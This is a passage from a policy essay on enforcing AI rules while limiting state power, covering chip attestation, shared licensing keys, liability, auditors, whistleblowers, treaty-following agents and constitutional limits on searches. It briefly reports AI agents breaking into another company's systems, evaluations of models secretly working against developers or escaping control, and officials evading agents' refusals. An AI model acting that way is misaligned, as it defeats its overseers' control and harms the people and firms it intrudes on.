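A government can control people without knowing much about them. Trask and colleagues warn that someone could process users' data in perfectly encrypted form and still use the results to manipulate them. They call such tools "morally agnostic" and ask who the flow of information is supposed to be ideal for. Chips that run only approved software have the same problem. An official who never sees a prompt could still remove a newspaper's translation model from the approved list before an election, or approve only chatbots that refuse to discuss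 a protest. The attestations would still correctly show that every machine was following the rules.

These techniques can greatly reduce one of the three kinds of state power, what the state knows. They can also increase what it may force people to do, and the authority to decide what belongs on the list can give officials a lot of discretion.

How far the chip centralises power depends on whether it only reports compliance or also enforces it. Harack and colleagues argue that their system avoids centralising power because the company keeps control of its hardware and data. This is fair as long as the system only shows whether the company complied, because an inspector who finds a violation must still persuade a government or court to act.

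Baker and colleagues also discuss chips that lock themselves, for example through offline licensing. Such a chip needs regular new permissions, much like the metered chips in Aguirre's plan. This would be very useful against smuggling, because a hidden chip would soon become worthless, so it could spare people some police searches. But whoever signs the permissions would again have an off switch. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to send Anthropic a letter and threaten penalties, whereas with offline licensing it could have let the permissions expire without notice.

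For secure boot, the chip's manufacturer usually already controls the list of approved software. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could take over that authority if nobody trusted the manufacturer. Leaving the list with a company keeps officials from controlling it themselves, but a company that dominates the market may not be a much better guardian, and its government can pressure it.

### Sharing control of the list

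The most common proposal is to require several parties to agree. Trask and colleagues compare this to a safe-deposit box that opens only with several keys. Cryptography can divide control of a computation in the same way, so that no single party can change it. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring approval from multiple parties for any enforcement action through the chips.

What the parties have to approve matters a great deal. Suppose five parties hold keys and a chip needs a new permission every month. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop the chip by refusing. If three must sign, stopping it takes three refusals, and if two must sign, it takes four. In general, with *n* key holders and *k* required signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop the chip. Requiring more signatures for renewal therefore makes a shutdown easier, when a safeguard should make it harder.

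A law could avoid this by letting chips run by default and requiring several signatures on an order to stop. That would protect lawful users better, but a smuggled chip hidden somewhere with no outside connection would never receive the order. A legislature would have to choose between the two defaults. For a limit on screening job applicants, chips should clearly run by default. Someone who believes that a single illegal training run could kill everyone would probably choose the opposite.

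Baker and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which the country or company under inspection would use a few of its own chips to issue the licences, and the inspector would monitor all communication with those chips. The inspector would know how many licences had been issued, but no outsider could switch off the machines. Rival countries may accept this more readily than a foreign off switch.

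Publishing the list would help restrain whoever controls it. Gloria Z recommends a public log of every version of the software. If a user's app refuses to connect to any version missing from the log, an official can't secretly direct one journalist to a special version that records everything. Outsiders could also see when a program disappeared from the list and demand a reason. This works less well if the developer keeps the program's code secret, because outsiders would see only that its fingerprint had changed.

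The key holders must also be independent of each other. The two agencies that would have held the Clipper chip's keys were both federal, which did little to reassure people who distrusted the federal government. A regulator, a court, an industry body and a civil liberties group would be harder for one politician to control, but slower to approve a harmless update. Under a treaty, governments could hold the keys, but two governments might agree to block a program that both find politically inconvenient.

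The same technology can restrict the state. Gloria Z mentions that auditors could use attestation to verify that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance. For example, police could be required to run face searches on machines that start a search only with a judge's digital signature, and an outside body could check the attestations without learning whom the police are looking for. That would back the AI Act's rule on authorisation with a technical limit. But the limit would cover only the machines that the police declare, and an intelligence service with its own data centre could still claim that secrecy prevents it from declaring any.

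## Liability, auditors, whistleblowers and other enforcement without constant monitoring

Checks in chips and cables cover only declared machines, and someone still has to decide what those machines may run. A government can also leave much of the detection to people who already have a reason to look for violations, such as victims, insurers, outside auditors and a company's own employees. None of them has to send the state data continuously. But each group notices only some violations, and the power that the state doesn't gain usually goes to someone else.

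| Design | Who detects a violation | What the state learns | What it misses | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and insurance | Victims, their lawyers, insurers | Whatever comes out in court | Harms nobody notices, and harms too large to pay for | Courts, insurers, firms that can afford cover |
| Independent audits | Auditors | A certificate or a published report | Anything outside the auditor's scope | Auditors, and whoever picks and pays them |
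| Whistleblowers | Employees | Tips about particular violations | Groups whose members all want to break the rule | The office that receives the tips |
| Treaty-following AI | The AI agent, by refusing | Which agents other states run | Agents outside the scheme | Whoever interprets the treaty |
| Resilience | Nobody has to | Weak points in hospitals, networks and laboratories | Attacks faster than the defence | Agencies that fund and direct the defences |

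### Paying for harm afterwards

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the company was careless. This is hard with AI because the evidence is on the developer's computers and experts disagree about what careful development looks like. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the product or activity caused the harm. For example, American courts hold people who blast rock with explosives liable however careful they are.

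Aguirre would reserve strict liability for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would get a safe harbour, a legal protection for anyone who meets certain conditions. A company could reduce its legal risk by making an assistant less independent, or by selling a program that only reads medical scans. A judge would still have to decide whether a system was highly autonomous, but only after someone had sued, with both sides present and a right of appeal. Officials would have much less discretion than they would under the licensing rules in the same plan.

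Illinois already enforces a limit on one use of AI through private lawsuits. Since 2008, its Biometric Information Privacy Act has required companies to get people's consent before collecting their face scans or fingerprints. Anyone whose rights a company violates can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about software that recognised faces in users' photos, and no government inspector had to look through those photos. However, the statute exempts state and local agencies, so it gives people no claim against the police.

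A victim also has to suspect something before suing. If an insurer rejects an applicant because of a hidden psychiatric prediction, the applicant will probably never learn why. An illegal training run has no victim until something goes wrong.

Dean Ball, who contributed to the Trump administration's AI strategy, objects to making developers pay for what other people do with their models. In *Where We Are Headed Part II*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagines a man who discovers a spring that makes people intelligent and sells them the water. Ball thinks the man shouldn't be liable for everything anyone does with human intelligence. He also describes a startup that turns a general model into a sales agent and sells it to another company. If the agent lies to a customer, at least three firms can blame each other.

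The comparison is persuasive when a person uses AI to do harm, but less so for the systems Aguirre has in mind. Unlike water, a highly autonomous agent chooses what to do next and can cause harm that none of its users asked for. Someone has to bear the cost of that harm, and the developer is usually best placed to reduce it.

### Why damages alone don't deter a catastrophe

Liability works badly when a company can cause far more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a firm has assets of $2 billion and its AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Better security would cost $100 million a year and reduce that chance to 0.1 percent.

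| Expected yearly cost | Without the security | With the security | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to everyone | $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million |
| Damages the firm would pay | $20 million | $2 million | $18 million |

The security costs $100 million and gives society $900 million of protection. But the firm would spend that $100 million to save only $18 million, so if it cares only about money, it won't buy it. Strict liability doesn't help, because a court can take no more than the $2 billion the firm has. The firm would need at least $11.1 billion to lose ($100 million divided by 0.9 percent) before the security saved it as much as it cost.

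The largest AI companies have more than that at stake, so in this example the problem is worse for small firms and people who run published models at home. If the harm were many trillions of dollars, the problem would affect the largest companies too. If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no plaintiff and no court. Damages by themselves are a poor way to prevent a catastrophe, although directors may also worry about prison or their reputations, which the calculation leaves out.

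Compulsory insurance can correct some of this. If the firm had to insure itself for the full $100 billion, an insurer pricing at exactly the expected loss would charge $1 billion a year without the security and $100 million with it. The firm would then buy the security. A much smaller policy could have the same effect. With $11.1 billion of cover, the security would lower the premium by just enough to pay for itself. A legislature therefore doesn't need to find an insurer that could pay for an entire catastrophe, as long as the precautions are cheap compared with the harm they prevent.

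The United States requires nuclear power stations to carry insurance. Each site has about $500 million of private cover, and the industry would share further costs up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The law caps the companies' liability at about that amount, so victims of a larger accident would depend on Congress for further compensation.

Insurers can set car premiums from long records of crashes, but they have no such record of AI disasters. Keep the Future Human suggests that developers of autonomous systems should back any safety guarantee with an estimated probability of failure and a justification for that estimate, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. The most ambitious version would use mathematical proof, which at present works only for quite short programs and simple properties. Until better estimates exist, insurers will have to guess the risk or inspect the systems.

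An insurer that inspects the AI companies it covers becomes a private regulator. It might demand records of users' conversations to see how often people misuse a chatbot, and investigators could later obtain those records, as they can from banks. A law that makes insurance compulsory should therefore also limit what insurers may collect. Even with that limit, the law may strengthen the largest AI companies, because they can afford premiums that a new competitor can't.

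### Licensed auditors and who pays them

An auditor can examine a company closely and tell the government only whether it passed. Under one popular proposal, the government sets safety standards and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Participation is voluntary, and developers certified by a licensed organisation gain partial protection from lawsuits. An organisation that fails to uphold the standards can lose its licence.

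California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, follows this model. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency that would also take complaints about them. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in October 2026 in support of compulsory annual audits, which suggests that the state still had no general audit requirement at that time.

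OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also proposes building a federal framework on state safety laws and strengthening the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. The state measures include Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup*.

The main danger with private auditors is capture, where an auditor serves the company it is supposed to check. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares the licensing proposal to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to another agency if one refused to give the top rating. The agencies also had government approval. An honest agency would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for dishonesty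 was years away. Scholl adds that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined just $745,000.

Opt-in schemes are also weak because a developer joins to reduce its liability, so it won't spend more on compliance than that protection is worth. The firm in the insurance example expects to pay $20 million a year in damages. Even complete immunity would be worth no more than that, so the firm would not accept an audit that made it spend $100 million on security. A captured auditor would make things worse, because its certificate would also weaken victims' claims.

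Experience with pollution audits suggests that changing how auditors are paid can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second team rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI auditors could also be assigned at random, although judging whether a model is safe is harder than measuring smoke. Random assignment would also prevent officials from choosing who inspects a company they dislike.

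Another option is an industry body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one for AI in the summer of 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues instead for a new expert agency that would also protect competition and personal data. An industry body would give the state less power than an agency would, but the companies it would supervise are enthusiastic about it, which is a good reason to ask who would run it.

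The state can also test models itself, but secrecy then becomes a problem. An executive order of June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system that gives the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House later said it would keep the details secret. The programme is officially voluntary, but Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, calls it licensing in practice, with requirements that nobody knows. De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review, as export rules did with the length of encryption keys, and keeping only the tests classified. A private auditor with published standards would give officials less discretion than the secret system does, even if the auditor saw more of the company.

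### What the embedded evaluators may see

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for outside auditors but is not legally binding.

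Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic about what auditors can achieve. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that limits on developing and releasing frontier AI can take forms that outsiders can verify and audit. OpenAI had announced its first group of evaluators two days before its publication, on 16 November. The details suggest that a willing auditor and a public promise are not enough.

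OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will run two assessments of OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

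ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Outsiders could learn far less from a finished product. The government doesn't automatically receive any of this material, but the public will get the evaluators' reports.

However, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with them. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that nobody has yet set standards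 for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

The restriction on conversations is the most serious one. An auditor who works from documents depends on the company to produce the right ones, and an employee who knows about a missing document can't mention it in confidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of organisations and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the programme doesn't give them the access Altman promised. Both judgements seem right. A voluntary programme can be useful, but the company being audited sets its terms and can change them.

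The evaluators also come from a small field. The many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on how to audit AI developers, include people from Apollo, METR and Transluce. Few people have the necessary skills, so those who help define a good audit may also carry it out. The methods are also immature. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than auditors' ways of evaluating them.

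Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, considers testing insufficient because evaluators have no power to make a company fix what they find. A paper she co-wrote, described in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), warns that auditing rules can shield established companies from new competitors, and that the industry's proposals focus on catastrophes and may miss civil rights violations. An evaluator checking whether a model might escape its developer's control may not notice that it screens job applicants unfairly.

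The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators in the leading laboratories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher uses them as a model for auditors under a ban on AI research. Inspectors employed by the state can't lose their jobs for annoying the company, but the state learns what they learn. A law could instead let private evaluators keep most of what they see to themselves and require them to report only defined violations.

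Governments could also use auditors to check each other. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies instead of waiting for futuristic technology. This could start sooner than most of the chip-based checks. But foreign auditors could also learn trade and military secrets, and auditors inside major companies would be poorly placed to find a laboratory that a government had hidden elsewhere.

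In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing practices. That summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta called this one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI says the suit is unfair. Such a lawsuit exposes a great deal about one company without permanent monitoring of other companies, but it starts only after something has gone wrong.

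### Rewards for people who report violations

A government that wants people to obey a rule can raise the penalty or improve its chance of catching violators. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the two approaches have different effects when companies or countries can choose whether to join. Larger fines deter cheating, but they may also discourage honest members, who risk punishment for something they didn't do.

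Suppose cheating is worth $50 million and inspectors catch one cheat in ten. The fine must exceed $500 million to make cheating unprofitable. If inspectors also wrongly punish 1 percent of honest members, each honest member has an expected loss of about $5 million. If inspectors instead caught half the cheats, a fine of just over $100 million would be enough, and an honest member's expected loss would fall to about $1 million.

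Whistleblowers can improve detection without the additional monitoring it normally requires. An employee already knows what happens in the office, and the state hears about it only if the employee reports it.

The best-known model is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC pays people who provide useful information 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Scher notes that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those percentages, the tips helped it collect somewhere between $6.7 billion and $20 billion. Whistleblowers can remain anonymous, and the law forbids their employers to retaliate.

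Few employees at AI companies know frontier training in detail, so one conscientious person could make a large difference. Protecting whistleblowers is also politically popular. *Radical Optionality* recommends secure channels for them to report risks to the right government office without fear of retaliation. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that the Congress elected in November 2026 might support whistleblower protection by majorities large enough to override a presidential veto (67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House).

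Copying the SEC's rewards would be harder. The SEC pays them from penalties, so its programme works best against companies with money. A small group training an illegal model in a rented warehouse might have no money for a penalty, and a government will not fine itself for running a secret project. An AI law would probably need a fixed reward from public funds or, for an international treaty, from an international fund. The reward would still fail to expose a group whose members all believe in the project.

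Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and two people sent more than half of them. Officials who can ignore a useless tip about a bank may feel obliged to investigate one about a dangerous AI. If they can search homes and computers, a resentful colleague could cause an innocent researcher a lot of trouble.

The more serious danger is a society of informers. By 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 unofficial informers, more than 1 percent of the population. They reported on the opinions and friendships of colleagues, neighbours and relatives. People could not tell who was informing, so they became careful with everyone. An AI office that pays for evidence of illegal training runs in companies is far from this, but it would be much closer if it enforced the MIRI draft's research ban by paying people to report friends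 who experiment at home.

A law can lower the risk by paying only for evidence of a defined violation by an organisation, and only after a court has confirmed the violation. It can also punish people who knowingly make false reports, and require the office to destroy tips that don't lead to a case. Without that last rule, the office would accumulate accusations against innocent people, and its records would have the same weakness as the database of bank reports.

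Whistleblowers can also restrain the state. Scher mentions that in 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities that went beyond the agency's legal charter. Their reports filled almost 700 pages and included evidence of illegal spying on American citizens. But the order came from the top, and the public heard about the abuses only after a journalist revealed many of them the following year. If a law forbids the military to use AI for mass surveillance, soldiers and officials need a way to report violations to someone who doesn't answer to the person giving the orders.

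### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

An AI agent is a system that can pursue a goal over many steps without detailed instructions. If governments use agents for military planning, espionage and trade, they could design the agents to keep some of the promises those governments have made. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that generally obey the state that runs them but refuse any action that would violate a particular treaty.

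Two governments would first agree on a text, such as a promise not to attack each other's power grids. Each would then run agents that check their orders and plans against that text. If an official told an agent to disable a foreign power station, the agent would refuse but continue its permitted work. The same approach could forbid agents to help with a coup or to carry out uncontrollably fast AI research.

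Treaties on AI face what the article calls a security-transparency trade-off. A government might have to reveal legitimate secrets to show that it never gives its agents forbidden orders. If the agent can't carry out a forbidden order, other governments have less need to see the orders, so they learn little beyond which agent is running.

They still have to verify that. A government could show inspectors an agent that refuses to attack power grids and keep a second that doesn't refuse. Attestation would confirm that the first agent is running but, as in data centres, wouldn't reveal the second.

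Even the right agent may not behave as intended, because an official could get around its refusals the same way people get around a chatbot's. The governments would need to test the agent together before approving it and again after every update.

Treaties are also vague, often because the negotiators could agree only on vague wording. The article discusses two ways to deal with this: agents could apply the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the governments could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. Whoever controlled that body's interpretations would in effect control what thousands or millions of agents do. A human official can ask a court for a second opinion before acting, but an agent in the middle of a military operation may have to decide at once.

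The article argues that a state should be legally responsible for what its agents do. This seems essential, since otherwise a government could blame the software for a violation. The article leaves out agents run by private companies and individuals. A domestic version for the public would again mean choosing between monitoring home computers and locking them, since people could otherwise replace the law-abiding agent with another one.

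The idea has a further advantage when applied to the government's own agents. Leaders who want to do something illegal have always needed many people to carry it out, and some of those people may refuse. AI agents that obey every order would remove that obstacle, whereas agents that refuse illegal orders would preserve some of it. Because the government itself would have joined the treaty, it could hardly complain that a private company had set the limits, as the Pentagon did about Anthropic's restrictions. It could still withdraw from the treaty or install different agents, but either step would probably require more people to cooperate and leave more evidence.

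### Stronger defences instead of restrictions

In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose relying much less on controlling who has AI and recommend resilience, the ability of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main example is computer security. When the internet let malicious programs spread between computers, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, and distributed fixes faster. Tools that find software flaws far better than any unaided human have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

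Kapoor and Narayanan would now extend this work to places that have few security experts, such as schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, where experts could use AI to deliberately attack systems and fix the weaknesses they find. They also suggest guarding against biological weapons through better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures also work against people who use a secret or foreign model, because an attacker needs the materials whether or not an AI helped with the plan.

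This approach doesn't require governments to search for small clusters of chips, and it doesn't depend on anyone obeying an AI law. It still works if a breakthrough makes dangerous models much cheaper to train. But it enlarges the state in other ways. Governments would have to spend more, coordinate many agencies and build early warning systems. DNA screening creates records about customers, and an agency that looks for weaknesses in hospital networks may gain access to patients' data. These powers concern dangerous materials and important infrastructure, which makes them easier to confine than a power to monitor everyone who uses AI.

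Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition may be painful. They note that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines in the early days of the internet, and they find it plausible that government intervention could have reduced the harm. They also accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, but estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

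Delaying attackers' access to a new model by a few months may matter a lot. Suppose defenders get the model four months before attackers do, and a hospital needs a year to replace its vulnerable software. The hospital will be exposed for eight months. If a temporary restriction gives defenders another six months, the exposure falls to two. The restriction makes repairs more valuable, but it is useless if nobody repairs anything in the meantime.

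People may not be able to repair the damage from some attacks in time. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval in Western countries, which was extraordinarily fast. A more lethal engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks. Good screening might stop most people from making one, but Bostrom's argument about rare fanatics applies if a single success is enough. It is also unclear what resilience to an uncontrolled superintelligence would consist of, since such a system could presumably find weaknesses faster than people could repair them.

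Resilience also doesn't protect people from many of the uses that legislators want to ban. A hospital can defend itself against hackers, but a job applicant has no useful way to defend against an employer's emotion-recognition software. The law should prohibit those uses and give people a right to sue when they discover that a company has ignored the ban.

Supporters of limits can adopt much of the resilience programme anyway. Keep the Future Human proposes a national effort to use AI to rewrite existing software so that it is verifiably secure, and OpenAI's blueprint also includes a resilience plan. Leicht expects security officials who find widely available, powerful AI intolerable to clash with people who find the likely government controls almost as bad. Each weakness that a government repairs leaves it one less attack to cite as a reason for monitoring people, though better defences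 won't settle that dispute.

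## Legal limits on the enforcer

Good auditors and better defences reduce what a government must find out for itself, but officials enforcing an AI law will still sometimes want to enter a data centre or see a company's records. Constitutions restrict how they may do this, and legislatures can add further restrictions. In the United States, the main constitutional rule is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only where there is probable cause, roughly a good reason to expect that the search will find something. Courts have worked out how this rule applies to inspections in cases about a flat, a junkyard and motels.

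### When inspectors need a warrant

In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector heard that a tenant named Camara was living in ground-floor rooms, which the building's permit did not allow. Camara refused three times to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the police arrested him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with him. The majority reasoned that a tenant at the door cannot know whether the law requires an inspection, how far the inspector may go, or whether anyone has authorised the visit, and that a judge can check all of this beforehand without reconsidering the city's housing policy.

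The ruling also made these warrants fairly easy to get. Police looking for stolen goods need a reason to think the goods are in a particular building. A housing inspector only has to show that conditions in the area as a whole, such as the age of its buildings, justify inspecting it. Inspectors should normally ask for a warrant only after someone has refused them entry. In *See v. Seattle*, decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the warrant rule to a locked commercial warehouse.

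Twenty years later, in *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed an exception for "closely regulated" businesses because their owners have less reason to expect privacy. Five plainclothes officers had inspected Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant in 1982 and found stolen vehicles. Under the exception, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must make them regular and predictable enough to replace a warrant. New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state's own constitution in 1992.

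Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, car and method of payment, keep the record for 90 days, and show it to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could spend six months in jail. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the duty to hand over the record. The majority objected that police could search a hotel ten times a day for three months, find nothing, and still arrest the owner for refusing the next search.

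The remedy was modest, since an officer can issue a subpoena, a formal demand for the records, without probable cause. If the owner objects, a neutral official must review the demand before the owner faces punishment, and the officer may guard the guest register in the meantime. Justice Antonin Scalia thought even this procedure was unnecessary for a quick look through the register, because traffickers use cheap motels to hold their victims.

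The U.S. Supreme Court also noted that it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify because they are not inherently dangerous, even though criminals can misuse them.

### Records that a company holds

A hotel can object to a demand for its register, but its guests may not be able to. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents had used subpoenas to get the bank records of a man they suspected of making untaxed whiskey. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect him, because the records belonged to the bank and he had voluntarily given it the information. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine, and it helps explain why American bank reporting could grow so much.

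The justices began to limit the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone company, about 100 locations a day. Five justices held that police generally need a warrant for such records, because they reveal almost everywhere a person goes and phones produce them automatically. The majority left *Miller* in place for ordinary business records.

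In June 2026 the Court extended the protection to much shorter periods. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union, police used a "geofence warrant" to ask Google which phones had been nearby. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the police wanted only two hours of data from Okello Chatrie's phone. Six justices still called obtaining that data a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

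### A data centre, a customer list and a prompt

An American company could probably insist on a warrant before AI inspectors entered its data centre, but the inspectors wouldn't need to suspect the company of anything. Under *Camara*, a judge could presumably approve a neutral plan, such as inspecting every site above a certain capacity once a quarter. Writing that schedule into the law would keep officials from singling out a company they dislike for weekly inspections. If inspectors feared that someone would erase evidence, they could ask for a warrant without telling the company, or guard the machines until a hearing.

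Congress might try to avoid the need for warrants by calling AI a closely regulated industry. *Burger* supports this a little, because the justices accepted a fairly new trade as a branch of an older, regulated one. But a data centre that runs payroll software is much more like a hotel than a gun shop, and the majority in *Patel* implied that the disputed inspection law could not by itself make hotels closely regulated. An exception limited to licensed laboratories that train the most dangerous models would have a better chance in court, especially after years of regulation.

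Searching homes would be much harder. Sixteen H100 chips in a basement give off enough heat that a thermal camera might detect them from the street. But in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), where agents had used such a camera to look for a marijuana grower's lamps, the Supreme Court held that pointing it at a house was a search that required a warrant. The easier warrants allowed in *Camara* probably wouldn't help. The Court accepted them partly because housing inspections were neither personal nor aimed at evidence of a crime, and a search of someone's computer for an illegal model would be both.

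A cloud provider's customer records have less protection. The provider could challenge a subpoena, but under *Miller* a customer probably couldn't object on constitutional grounds to the state learning its name and how many chips it rented each month. A minute-by-minute record of one person's work over several months looks more like the phone data in *Carpenter*. Congress can also protect customers. Two years after *Miller*, it passed a law that, with many exceptions, lets bank customers learn of and contest federal demands for their records.

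Prompts are probably the best protected of the three. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the government needs a warrant to get the contents of someone's emails from an email provider, and people tell chatbots things they are unlikely to put in an email. The Supreme Court has not yet decided a case about prompts, but the reasoning in *Chatrie* supports similar protection.

Even then, a warrant might cover many people. A geofence warrant starts with a place and asks who was there, and investigators could similarly ask a chatbot company for everyone who had asked about a certain virus. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026) says the justices left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was specific enough and supported by probable cause. Their answer could affect how broadly investigators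 can search chatbot records.

The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government. A chatbot company may read conversations under its own terms of service and report what it finds. If a law forced it to read every conversation, a court might treat the company as an agent of the state and apply the Fourth Amendment to it. American law avoids this problem by requiring companies to report child abuse images they discover without requiring them to search for any.

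### European limits on storing data

*Patel* did not change hotels' duty to keep a guest register. In Europe, a government also has to justify making a company store the data. Under the principle of proportionality, a law that interferes with privacy must have a legitimate aim, help achieve it, go no further than necessary, and not burden people more than the aim is worth.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The judges still struck the directive down, because it covered people with no connection to any crime and didn't require a court or other independent body to approve access. Two years later, in *Tele2 Sverige*, they held that member states'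 own laws couldn't require such general storage to fight crime either.

A law that made chatbot companies keep everyone's prompts for a year, so that officials could later check them for forbidden uses, would probably fail in the EU even if no official ever read them. The closest case comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court found that Russia had violated the right to private life by making messaging services store all users' messages for six months and help the authorities decrypt them. The AI Act allows officials to order one company to preserve its data during an investigation, and such an order would be much easier to defend if they kept it narrow.

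These rulings have not ended general storage. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice allowed it for a limited time when a state faces a serious, real threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. The French government declared such a threat in 2021, ordered companies to keep everyone's connection data for a year, and has renewed the order since. France's highest administrative court also let the police use the stored data in serious criminal cases through a separate procedure. In 2024 the Court of Justice even allowed France to use stored internet addresses to identify people who illegally share films, but it required companies to keep those addresses strictly apart from other data so that officials couldn't piece together someone's private life.

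### Bans on using the data for something else

Constitutional rules are weaker once officials have the data lawfully. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. When one of those foreigners writes to an American, the message goes into the same database, which the FBI may search for the American's name without asking a judge. The government defends these searches on the grounds that it collected the messages lawfully.

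Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* recounts that courts have begun to question such searches. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that they need their own constitutional justification. A judge in Brooklyn later found that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for one US resident's messages, but she let prosecutors keep the evidence.

The FBI had internal rules about when agents could search the database. According to Locke Step, the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper searches in an April 2022 opinion, including searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) adds that agents had improperly searched for state and federal politicians. Officials say they have since corrected the problem.

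Agencies have also used Section 702 for a growing range of purposes. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, which says that a power justified by the need to fight terrorism is now used to investigate drugs and cybercrime. But as with the bank reports, officials didn't necessarily break the law, because the original purpose, "foreign intelligence", was broad enough to include much of this.

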